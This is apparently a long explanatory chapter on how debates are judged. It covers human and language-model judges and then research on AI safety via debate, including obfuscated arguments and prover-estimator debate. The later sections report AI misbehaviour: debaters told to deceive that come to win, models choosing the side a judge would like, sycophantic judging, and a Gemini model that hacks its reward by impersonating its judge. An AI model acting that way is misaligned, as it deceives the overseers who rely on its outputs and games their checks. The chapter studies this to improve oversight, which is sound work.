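Sen and colleagues compared the top and bottom quarters of speeches by score. The top speakers had higher and more varied pitch, showed more surprise on their faces, and used more negative language. The higher pitch could mean livelier delivery, or that more of the top speakers were women. These differences don't show that judges rewarded any of the features, since people with better arguments may also sound livelier. The 717 speeches came from only 140 debaters, about five each, so a few excellent debaters with unusual voices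 could account for much of the difference.

Smiling with both mouth and eyes was associated with lower scores when the researchers considered only faces, but with higher scores when they added words and voice to the model. This reversal makes such data a risky basis for coaching debaters.

They also recorded debaters' gender and whether they were native English speakers, so others could use the database to study both kinds of bias. A gap in average scores would not by itself show bias, because the groups might differ in experience. Scores also can't be used to test Rooney's complaint that judges gave women advice about their tone and men advice about their arguments, because that would require a record of what the judges told them.

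According to Sen and colleagues, the rules until recently required judges to weigh content and manner equally, but judges had favoured content for years. Some judges now think manner gets too little credit. Two judges who disagree about this can rank the same round differently even if neither is careless or prejudiced.

### Debates decided by a change of vote

Some debates poll the audience before and after instead of using expert judges. *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes* describes Danish television debates, broadcast between 1975 and 1985, in which the voters were panels of 100 randomly chosen residents of one town, Silkeborg. They voted yes, no or undecided by secret push-button, once after the two debaters briefly presented their views and again at the end. The winner was the debater whose side gained more support between the two votes.

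The researchers then looked for features that winners shared, counting only debates in which exactly one debater had the feature. Debaters who ended their questioning of witnesses on a point of their own won 19 times and lost twice. Those with an intense gaze won all 11. Debaters whose closing speech rested on one main reason won 11 and lost three, while those who offered several separate reasons won two and lost 12. Debaters gained no advantage by using more statistics than their opponents, and the side that got more laughs usually lost.

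Men won eight of the ten debates between a man and a woman. This could be chance, and the researchers think education is a better explanation than gender. Debaters with university degrees won ten debates and lost two against debaters without degrees, and fewer than half of the women had a degree.

The study's evidence that fair arguers tend to win is weak, since teams that were more hostile than their opponents won four debates and lost four. The researchers also classified the debaters' behavior themselves, and they already knew who had won. They discussed doubtful cases and had no hypothesis to defend, but a debater's gaze may well look more intense to someone who knows that the debater won.

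In *Winning on the Merits* (2017), Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues studied how much an audience's verdict depends on content and how much on style. They used transcripts of 118 debates from Intelligence Squared U.S., a series in which experts argue before a live audience and the side that gains more votes wins.

A model that used only counts of style features, such as pronouns, questions, numbers, emotional words and replies to the other side, picked the winner in 66.1% of debates. Applause and laughter alone gave 58.5% at best, and always guessing the same side would have given about 50%.

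To represent content, software divided each debate into topics, about 14 on average, and the model treated each topic as strong or weak for each side. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people was a strong topic for abolition. The model was not given these labels, so it calculated the supporting side's score as the maximum, over all possible sets of labels *h*, of *w* · (*F*<sub>pro</sub>(*h*) − *F*<sub>con</sub>(*h*)). Here *F* adds up a side's features, counting those on strong and weak topics separately, and *w* is a set of weights learned from the other debates. The model scored the opposing side the same way with the subtraction reversed, and predicted that the side with the higher score would win.

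Adding content to style raised the model's accuracy by about eight percentage points to 73.7%, or 87 debates instead of 78. The gain depended on the labels the model started from. With random starting labels, accuracy was 67.8%, only two debates better than style alone. The measure of content is also partly a subtler measure of style, because in a new debate the model has to infer which topics are strong from how people talk about them. Debaters tended to say "we" and use formal, concrete words on strong topics, and to say "you" and use more emotionally intense words on weak ones.

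Ratings by human readers are better evidence that content mattered. Wang and colleagues showed three people the arguments from 20 debates without the results. On average, the readers rated 44.4% of the winners' topics as strong, compared with 30.1% of the losers'. They often disagreed about particular topics, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for more than two raters) of 0.32. "Strong" meant only that an argument seemed persuasive, so none of this evidence shows whether the winning arguments were sound.

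Comparing an audience's votes before and after a debate measures whether people changed their minds about the motion, which a trained judge's ballot doesn't. Suppose 60 people in a hall of 100 start in favour of a motion, 20 against and 20 undecided. At the end, 65 are in favour, 33 against and two undecided. The opponents win because they gained 13 votes and the supporters gained five, although most of the hall still supports the motion. An expert judge might have preferred the supporters, who may have answered every objection but had fewer people to win over.

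The count also misses a listener who goes from barely agreeing to being certain. Somebody who wants a side to win can easily manipulate it by claiming to be undecided at first. Danish jurors chosen at random had less reason to do this than people who had come to see a favourite speaker. A trained judge is better able to compare how well two teams argued, but has to guess what listeners would think.

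### Language models as judges of debate

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models rate 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5, based on how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and older automated systems produced the rest.

The researchers measured agreement between pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, using weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. They then replaced one person in each pair with a model. Some models agreed with the remaining person as well as the original partner had, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed better. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did badly, and OpenAI's much more advanced o3 also did badly on some measures.

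A model doesn't need superhuman judgment to agree with people better than they agree with each other. If individual raters are erratic, a model that stays close to the average opinion will match each of them better than they match one another. The task was also easier than judging a tournament, because many of the automated speeches were poor and an opening speech doesn't have to answer an opponent's case. Some of the automated speeches were written by the 2019 model GPT-2.

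Models and people differed more in the scores they gave than in how they ranked speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but it gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, nearly two points lower than people did. A developer who used Qwen's ratings as rewards would penalize weak speeches much more heavily than one who used human ratings.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five judging models they chose preferred these to the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether they would have agreed with the models. The models may have been rewarding neat formatting, since GPT-4.1's speeches were in tidy paragraphs and the human speeches were transcripts of people talking.

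Earlier models had much more trouble judging whole debates. Liang and colleagues asked the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to name a winner in each of their 22 knockout debates, three times per debate. It named a winning team 35% of the time, while picking at random would have scored 43%. It never chose an opening team, and in 56 of 66 attempts it chose the closing opposition, which speaks last. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last team seems convincing because nobody can reply to it.

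The paper's own system, Debatrix, used the weaker GPT-3.5 to analyse one speech at a time, drawing on its notes on the earlier speeches, much as a policy judge keeps a flow. It assessed argument, evidence, language and clash separately before combining them. This raised accuracy to 52% and spread the choices much more evenly over the four teams. With so few debates, 52% is not clearly better than chance, and always choosing the opening opposition would have scored 73%.

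*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 32 British Parliamentary debates, giving each model the transcripts and WUDC's judging manual. On average, each model placed a team about one rank away from its official position. A random ranking would be off by 1.25 ranks on average, so the models did only a little better than guessing.

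The models also had to predict each speaker's score, and about 70% of their predictions were within five points of the official score. Official scores varied so little that if the models had guessed the average for every speech, more than 90% of their predictions would probably have been that close, though nobody had told them the average.

These results are for models from 2024, and later models may do far better. Neither test had a second human panel judge the same debates, so we don't know how well a person would have done. Another panel might also have disagreed with the official result in some of the rounds the models appeared to get wrong. The models read transcripts, while the judges had heard the speakers.

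### Skilled advocates and the order of speeches

A legal judge has to decide the case, not which lawyer argued better. Suttle and Lillis therefore worry that a legal judge might let the better advocate win, as a debate judge is supposed to do. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had split. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of various models, most of them from 2025, decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

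The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so an advocate that won much more than half the time was probably winning because of how it argued. They measured a judge's persuadability as |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins in *n* cases. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, persuadability is 0.25. Every judge was persuadable to some extent. In the most one-sided pairing of advocates, the stronger one won about 73% of the time when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget, and about 90% when it was DeepSeek's chat model.

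A judge can score low on this measure because it sticks to its own view of the case or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases from the facts alone, then showed it only an argument for the other side. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in about 10% of cases. GPT-5-nano, set to minimal reasoning, changed its decision in 82%. It had seemed the least persuadable judge when it heard both sides, mainly because the opposing arguments cancelled out.

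Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments reversed 58% of GPT-5-nano's decisions, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. It reversed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions, but that may have little to do with order, because Gemini departed from its usual answer in about one run in ten even without any arguments. Two identical runs would therefore have disagreed about as often. Claude Sonnet 4.5, again with a large reasoning budget, reversed 18% of its decisions after the swap but departed from its usual answer only 3% of the time without arguments. The order probably did affect Claude's decisions, unless the arguments made the cases closer.

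Claude's decisions also depended on how an argument was presented. It changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the same argument came as a reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is talking to them. A judge that hears both sides before deciding is less exposed to sycophancy because it can't agree with both.

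Both people and language models show this kind of inconsistency outside debates too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare pairs of answers to ordinary questions, showing them each pair in both orders. When the answers were of similar quality, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. Human judges were inconsistent in about a third of the difficult pairs.

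Feng and colleagues also counted how many of a judge's preferences would have to change to form a consistent ranking. This count would detect the loops that can arise when British Parliamentary judges compare four teams in pairs. Asking a model to write down its criteria before judging reduced inconsistency from changes of order by 16% and inconsistency in rankings by 11%.

### Can a model judge as an ordinary voter would?

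Language models have far more knowledge than the ordinary intelligent voter, so a model has to set aside more knowledge than most human judges do to judge as that voter would.

Tiwari and colleagues put models in this role by giving them the WUDC manual, but measured only how well the models' rankings matched the official ones. A model could use specialist knowledge and still get the ranking right if that knowledge didn't affect who won. It could also get the ranking wrong because it lost track of the arguments, even if it ignored everything it was supposed to ignore.

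Liang and colleagues say that Debatrix leads models to judge debates by what the debaters said rather than by the models' prior beliefs. They point to a case study, which can illustrate this but can't show how often it happens.

Suttle and Lillis offer indirect evidence. In 34 of 40 comparisons, models were easier to persuade in American cases than in Irish ones, and Suttle and Lillis assumed that models know American law better. That knowledge could have made the models more confident in their own views and so harder to persuade, but it may instead have helped them recognise a good legal argument. However, Suttle and Lillis had not asked the models to set their knowledge aside, they used only five cases from each jurisdiction, and only 13 of the 40 differences were statistically significant.

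A more direct test could use the earlier example of a government team that claims 85% of 16- and 17-year-olds voted in a foreign election. The researcher would pick one country where this was true and another where the real figure was 55%, and check that the model could give both figures but an ordinary newspaper reader could not. The model would then judge two transcripts that differed only in the name of the country. If the government team came first in 60% of runs with the true claim and 45% with the false one, knowledge that the ordinary reader lacks would have lowered the team's rate of first places by 15 percentage points.

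The test also needs a claim that the ordinary voter would recognise as false, such as that Syria is in South America. Otherwise a model could pass by accepting every claim. The model's explanations would not be enough evidence, because they might describe the 85% figure as "implausible" even if the model had rejected it by comparing it with the correct figure.

Human judges could take the same test. Scott asked whether coaches voted for the side they agreed with, but did not test whether they could ignore a fact they knew. An economist who has to credit a fluent but mistaken account of exchange rates may find it as hard as a language model does.

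## When does rewarding persuasion lead a judge to the truth?

Judges can agree on who won every debate and still be wrong about whether the motions are true. Whether rewarding persuasion leads a judge to the truth depends on what the contestants can hide or invent, and on what the judge can check. Economists began with a simple case, in which a decision-maker has to rely on facts from people who want a particular decision.

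### Rivals who can hide facts but not invent them

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies advisers who can withhold facts but cannot invent them. A court works roughly like this when every document is genuine but neither side volunteers the ones that hurt its case.

Suppose the town deciding whether to build a reservoir hears from a construction firm that wants the contract and has a survey grading the valley from 1 (leaks badly) to 5 (watertight). If the grade is 5, the firm will show the survey. The town's leaders know this, so if the firm says nothing, they can conclude that the grade is 4 or lower. That gives a firm with a 4 a reason to show its survey too, then a firm with a 3, and so on. A firm with a 1 gains nothing by showing its survey, but its silence reveals the grade, so the town learns the truth from one biased adviser whatever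 the grade is.

This worked only because the leaders knew that the survey existed and what the firm wanted. Leaders who have never heard of the survey will read nothing into the firm's silence. Milgrom and Roberts find that a well-informed and suspicious decision-maker may not need competing advisers. A naive or ignorant one can't generally rely on competition to bring out the facts, but competition helps much more if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. A farmer whose land the reservoir would flood will produce the survey if it shows a leak, and the firm will produce it if it doesn't. Gentzkow and Kamenica's more general requirement is that, whatever the facts are, somebody in the contest must want them known.

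Two debaters on opposite sides usually meet this condition, but only if both have the facts. A farmer who has never seen the survey can't produce it. The model also assumes that the firm can't forge a survey, but a debater can do roughly the same thing by inventing a turnout figure.

### When a reply counts as an answer

Judges also have limited time. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) imagine a listener who can hear only two arguments. Five equally important facts each favour one debater or the other, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all five facts, but they can't lie and can point only to facts in their own favour.

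The five facts have 32 possible combinations. The table shows how many of them lead the listener to the wrong decision under different rules.

| Rule | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks, and wins by showing any two favourable facts | 10 |
| One debater speaks, and wins by showing two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters show one fact at the same time (best possible rule) | 5 |
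| One debater shows a fact and the other replies with one (best possible rule) | 3 |

The first rule fails whenever the speaker has exactly two favourable facts, which can happen in ten ways. The second rule is better because a speaker with three favourable facts always has two in the same group, while a speaker with only two usually doesn't.

The best rule for replies specifies which facts count as answers to which others. If the first debater points to fact 1, for example, the second can win only by replying with fact 2. Fact 3 is just as important, but facts 1 and 3 don't count as answers to each other. This rule lets the listener learn more from each reply, even though it looks arbitrary. The second debater would have used fact 2 if it had been available, so if they reply with anything else, the listener can infer that fact 2 favours the first debater and learns three facts from two arguments.

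People already seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to reply with only one example, from Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of another group chose Brussels. Manila is no better than Cairo as evidence about the world's capitals, but if the speaker chose Cairo, a listener may wonder why they couldn't find an example closer to Bangkok.

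But following this intuition would not make the listener more accurate. A rule that debaters must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city outside the Far East with another city outside it, produces seven wrong decisions, which is more than when only one debater speaks under a good rule.

The dropped-argument rule in policy debate rests on a similar inference, that debaters who don't answer an argument had no answer. This inference is reasonable only if they had time to respond.

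Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a rule under which the listener always decides correctly after checking at most one fact. The first debater names three facts as favourable, without proving any of them, and the second wins by showing that one of the three is not. A first debater who has three favourable facts is safe, but one with two or fewer has to include a false claim. Glazer and Rubinstein set this rule aside because they wanted to study how arguments answer each other, but it is close to the idea behind AI debate, since the first debater can lie and the listener relies on the second to identify the lie.

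### Rewarding AI systems only for winning

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems with such a contest. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and each system is rewarded only for winning. Irving and colleagues hypothesized that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, the best way to win is to be honest.

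Debate between the systems differs from a tournament in two important ways. The systems choose which answers to defend, and may choose the same one, so no system has to argue for a falsehood. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, without answering all of them.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The systems follow a single line of argument until they reach something the judge can settle, without listing everything that matters about the two places. The judge can put some trust in the result because either system would have taken a different line if it had a better one.

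Their example of counting prime numbers is more exact. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob, who can do the counting himself, identifies a wrong half. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 splits, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. As long as Bob keeps choosing correctly, a false total always leads to a false claim about a single number.

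Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need, to show how far this could go. A judge who can quickly check a proposed solution can handle the problems in a class called NP. If the same judge listens to a long debate between perfect players, the judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much bigger. In symbols, Alice's answer to a question *q* is right if

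∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …).

This means that Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁ from Bob, she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge *H* accepts her answer. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Real systems don't play perfectly, and people are not error-free algorithms.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only a few pixels of each picture. Two programs that could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one honestly arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

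The dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance. When it could instead win if the judge made any mistake, the honest program's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Making debaters commit to a claim therefore helped the honest program a great deal. But neither program could fake a pixel, so the experiment is closer to the economists' models than to a debate in words.

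*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, gave two reasons to doubt that debate leads judges to the truth. Telling the truth might be easier than lying only when the facts are easy to check, and people might misjudge debaters who are much better at persuasion and deception than they are. Irving and colleagues shared the second concern and titled one part of their paper "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both systems when both are honest, but without a ready-made test of honesty, the systems could agree on a consistent lie. The method therefore needs each system to have a reason to expose the other.

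### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can win the argument about counting primes because he can count them himself. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real systems don't have. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters could exploit that limit by making an argument so complicated that nobody could find the mistake in it. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

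Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with another example about primes. Multiplying two 300-digit primes gives a number of about 600 digits. A fast test will show that this number is not prime but won't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that the number is prime, though both she and Bob know it isn't. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. He guesses a range, Alice divides it into ten more, and they repeat this until the judge has a single number to check. That number almost certainly isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

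To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the "prover", still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the "estimator", only has to say how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks one of the claims, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down. In the last round the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's probability was in the direction she named.

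Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, while maintaining that they can't all be true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the judge finds the claim true, she gains 0.1, and if it is false she loses 0.9. Since the claim has a 90% chance of being true, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

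She can't profit, because she knows no more than Bob about where the flaw is. Bob can also keep saying that her original claim is false, and she earns nothing at the start of the debate for disagreeing with him. If he tries to cheat by giving a 10% chance to a claim she can prove, she says this is too low, proves the claim and gains 0.9.

Similarly, code reviewers often can't find a bug by reading a program, but they can guess which parts are likely to have one and ask the programmer for tests of those parts.

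Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a prover with a false claim, using computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can also win, but only with a "stable" argument. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, up to a sixth of all the studies could be worthless without changing the majority finding, so this argument has *ρ* = 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps has *ρ* = 100.

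An honest prover could therefore lose with a correct but delicate argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true delicate arguments from false ones, and rejecting both is safer. That seems right for a safety method, though some of the most valuable things an AI system could tell people may depend on long chains of exact reasoning.

The theorem's guarantee is practical only for arguments that the prover splits into a few claims at a time, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims at each stage. With ten claims, this factor is about a billion. The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected a mistake in the original main theorem caused by their definition of stability.

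### Judging a story without reading it

To test whether debate works, researchers need questions they can answer but the judge can't. They often use reading comprehension questions. Both debaters read a short story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge, who hasn't read the story, chooses between the answers.

Early results were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions of this kind.

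In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results with experienced human debaters who argued at greater length and could show the judge short quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in "consultancy", where one expert argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues also compared these debaters with less skilled AI ones and found that greater skill made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

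In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues then had language models debate the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models were right 76% of the time as judges, compared with 48% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive, without rewarding them for being right, also made the judges more accurate.

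These results are good evidence that rewarding persuasion can help a judge, but the task suits debate unusually well. Both debaters had the text containing the answer, and judges could tell which quotations came from it. Milgrom and Roberts would have predicted success under these conditions, because a debater could leave out an inconvenient passage but couldn't make one up, and the opponent could quote what was missing.

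Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where nothing was hidden. Debate may be better at passing on facts than at making up for a judge's weaker reasoning, which is the harder problem if AI systems become much more capable than their human judges.

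### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Unlike an unfamiliar story, masks and vaccines are topics people already have opinions about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles.

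Participants gave a first answer and then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for three rounds. In some sessions, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. The table shows how often participants were right.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
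| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After a debate, participants were about ten percentage points more accurate than after talking to a single adviser. This comparison favors debate, because an adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. Debate improved on the participants' own first answers by about seven points.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics. The advantage for sceptics could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show that debate works better for people with mainstream views than for sceptics.

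In 140 of the single-adviser sessions, where the adviser had no opponent, the participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Participants gave up the right answer about half the time. When participants started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, they changed their minds about three-quarters of the time. This is some support for Aristotle's view that the truth is generally easier to argue, but the advantage was much too small to rely on.

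Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, though not by enough. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after talking to one adviser. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25, so participants did slightly better than that after a debate and worse after talking to one adviser.

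Rahman and colleagues repeated the study with language models as judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after reading a debate, about as often as people were. It was right 78.5% of the time when the researchers gave it the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a person from the human study, told it to judge as that person would, and told the debaters about the person too.

That improvement is hard to explain, since pretending to be somebody with doubts about vaccines doesn't give a model any more knowledge. It also didn't bring the model's verdicts closer to those of the real participants. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with them 66.1% of the time when imitating them and 67.9% of the time when it wasn't. The same model was both debater and judge, so these results are little evidence about a judge who knows less than the debaters. The researchers also used climate claims, but only as a further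 check with AI judges.

### Rewarding persuasion or rewarding truth

If researchers know the right answers, they can reward debaters for helping the judge find them rather than for winning. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards and kept the rest of the debate the same. It used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model and questions about short stories that the judge, another language model, hadn't seen.

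The researchers varied the debaters' instructions rather than retraining the models. They started with 35 written instructions, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "You invent data", and ran tournaments between debaters who followed them. After each tournament, they dropped the worst half of nearly every type of instruction and had a model write variations on the rest. In one version, an instruction survived by winning debates, while in the other, pairs of instructions survived if they led the judge to the right answer.

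Reedi and colleagues compared the judge's accuracy after 20 generations on the practice questions with its accuracy on new ones. The gap was smaller with the persuasion reward in 10 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13.94 percentage points. They conclude that competition teaches reasoning that transfers better to new questions.

A method can have a smaller gap between practice and new questions without making the judge more accurate on new ones. For example, one method might score 90% on practice questions and 75% on new ones, while another scores 76% and 75%. The more important result is accuracy on new questions, where Reedi and colleagues say that persuasion often matched or beat the truth reward. But some of their tests had only three practice questions and three new ones, and the advantage was clearest with small sets. With 100 questions and the medium-sized model, the truth reward had a slightly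 smaller gap.

They also found that instructions that won more debates made the judge more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89 in one test. The correlation included a group of instructions they had bred to be bad, such as "You use incoherent arguments". Incoherent debaters lose and confuse the judge, so part of the correlation may only reflect the difference between competent and incompetent debaters.

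In an example run with the smallest model, the instructions based on rational argument led for most of the tournament, but those based on deception overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion alone can encourage deception. A judge who hasn't read the story can catch an invented detail only if the other debater exposes it convincingly, and judging by the results, this became harder as the liars improved.

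*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes an experiment that trained models on debates against copies of themselves. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge had no such benefit. Both methods rewarded persuasion, so the presence of an opponent seems to explain the difference.

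### Debaters that believe the wrong answer

In most of these experiments, researchers count a debater as lying if it defends the wrong answer. But a model that believes the wrong answer is not lying, and may defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the right one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tried to separate lying from being mistaken.

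Researchers asked four language models about moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, wording each question several ways. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated each other, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when they defended what they believed.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but it is weaker support than it looks. On a given question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing for it, so its own opinions probably influenced its decisions a lot. Language models learn from similar data and may share many opinions. If so, a model defending what it believes is often defending what the judge believes too. The questions also have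 no agreed answers, so the researchers couldn't measure the judge's accuracy. Even if sincere debaters argue better, this helps the judge only when their beliefs are true.

Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and told it the judge was a person with opposing views. The models often switched to the side this judge would prefer. Letting debaters choose their answers was one of the original safeguards in AI debate, because then nobody had to lie. But a debater trying to win may still choose an answer it doesn't believe if it expects the judge to like it.

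Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments rather than judging a debate. It usually rated arguments that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Rewarding the quality of individual arguments might therefore encourage different behaviour from rewarding wins.

### How a tournament round compares

According to both the theory and the experiments, rewarding persuasion leads a judge to the truth only when each debater has an opponent who can expose errors, the judge has evidence to check, and the disagreement comes down to steps the judge can follow. Debate fails in the 600-digit example because the opponent can't find the error. It does well on short stories because the judge can trust the quotations, and on counting primes because the last step is easy.

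A British Parliamentary round does best on the third condition, because speakers must be clear to the ordinary intelligent voter. It does badly at exposing a false premise in an argument that is easy to follow, because opponents who have only just learned the motion may know no more than the speaker, and the judge has nothing to check. When Sally Rooney and her partner invented a history of Bosnia, the other teams had no text to quote.

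Policy debate provides better opponents and better evidence because debaters research the topic for a year and must follow rules on quotation. This is close to the reading experiments, where a genuine quotation from the story settles what the story says, but an economist who is quoted accurately can still be wrong about what will happen to the economy. Policy debate is much worse at giving the judge steps they can follow. Spreading, or speaking very fast to fit in more arguments, is a simpler form of obfuscation because the opponent could find every flaw but doesn't have time to point them all out.

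Even a round that met all three conditions would settle only part of most motions. Two well-prepared teams could establish how many 16-year-olds voted in another country, but no quotation could establish how much turnout should matter in deciding who gets the vote.

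## Which debate rules suit rewards for AI systems?

A tournament has to rank debaters fairly, whichever side they were assigned. Developers who use an AI judge usually want a correct or well-founded answer, and a rule that makes a tournament fairer can make it harder to get one.

Rewards also shape a model more directly than ballots shape a student. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models this way on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the model had no opponent, it learned to add commentary to its solutions that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90% of the time by the time training was 30% complete. Its scores kept rising while its answers got worse.

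Researchers do not appear to have tested the rules of competitive debate one by one as rewards. The recommendations below are therefore inferences from each rule's purpose and from experiments with AI judges.

### One exchange, scored four ways

Suppose two AI systems argue about whether a reservoir in a certain valley would hold water. System A says it would, and System B says it would leak. The developers know B is right because a town built the reservoir and it leaked.

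A makes 12 short claims. Eight are true but minor, and four are false. B makes four claims, all true, and uses the rest of its words to refute two of A's false ones, leaving A's other ten claims unanswered. A replies to one of B's claims and leaves the other three unanswered.

A's two surviving falsehoods are very different. One is that no reservoir has ever leaked. The other is that engineers found a thick layer of clay under the valley in 2015. A backs this second claim with a clear explanation of why clay holds water.

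| Scoring rule | System A | System B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered claims | 10 | 3 | A |
| Imagined voter (points of support) | 9 | 7 | A |
| Change in the judge's belief (percentage points) | +10 | −10 | A |
| Known answer | 0 | 1 | B |

A reward that counts unanswered claims reinforces making many claims. A would have done even better with 20 claims, and had no reason to check whether any were true.

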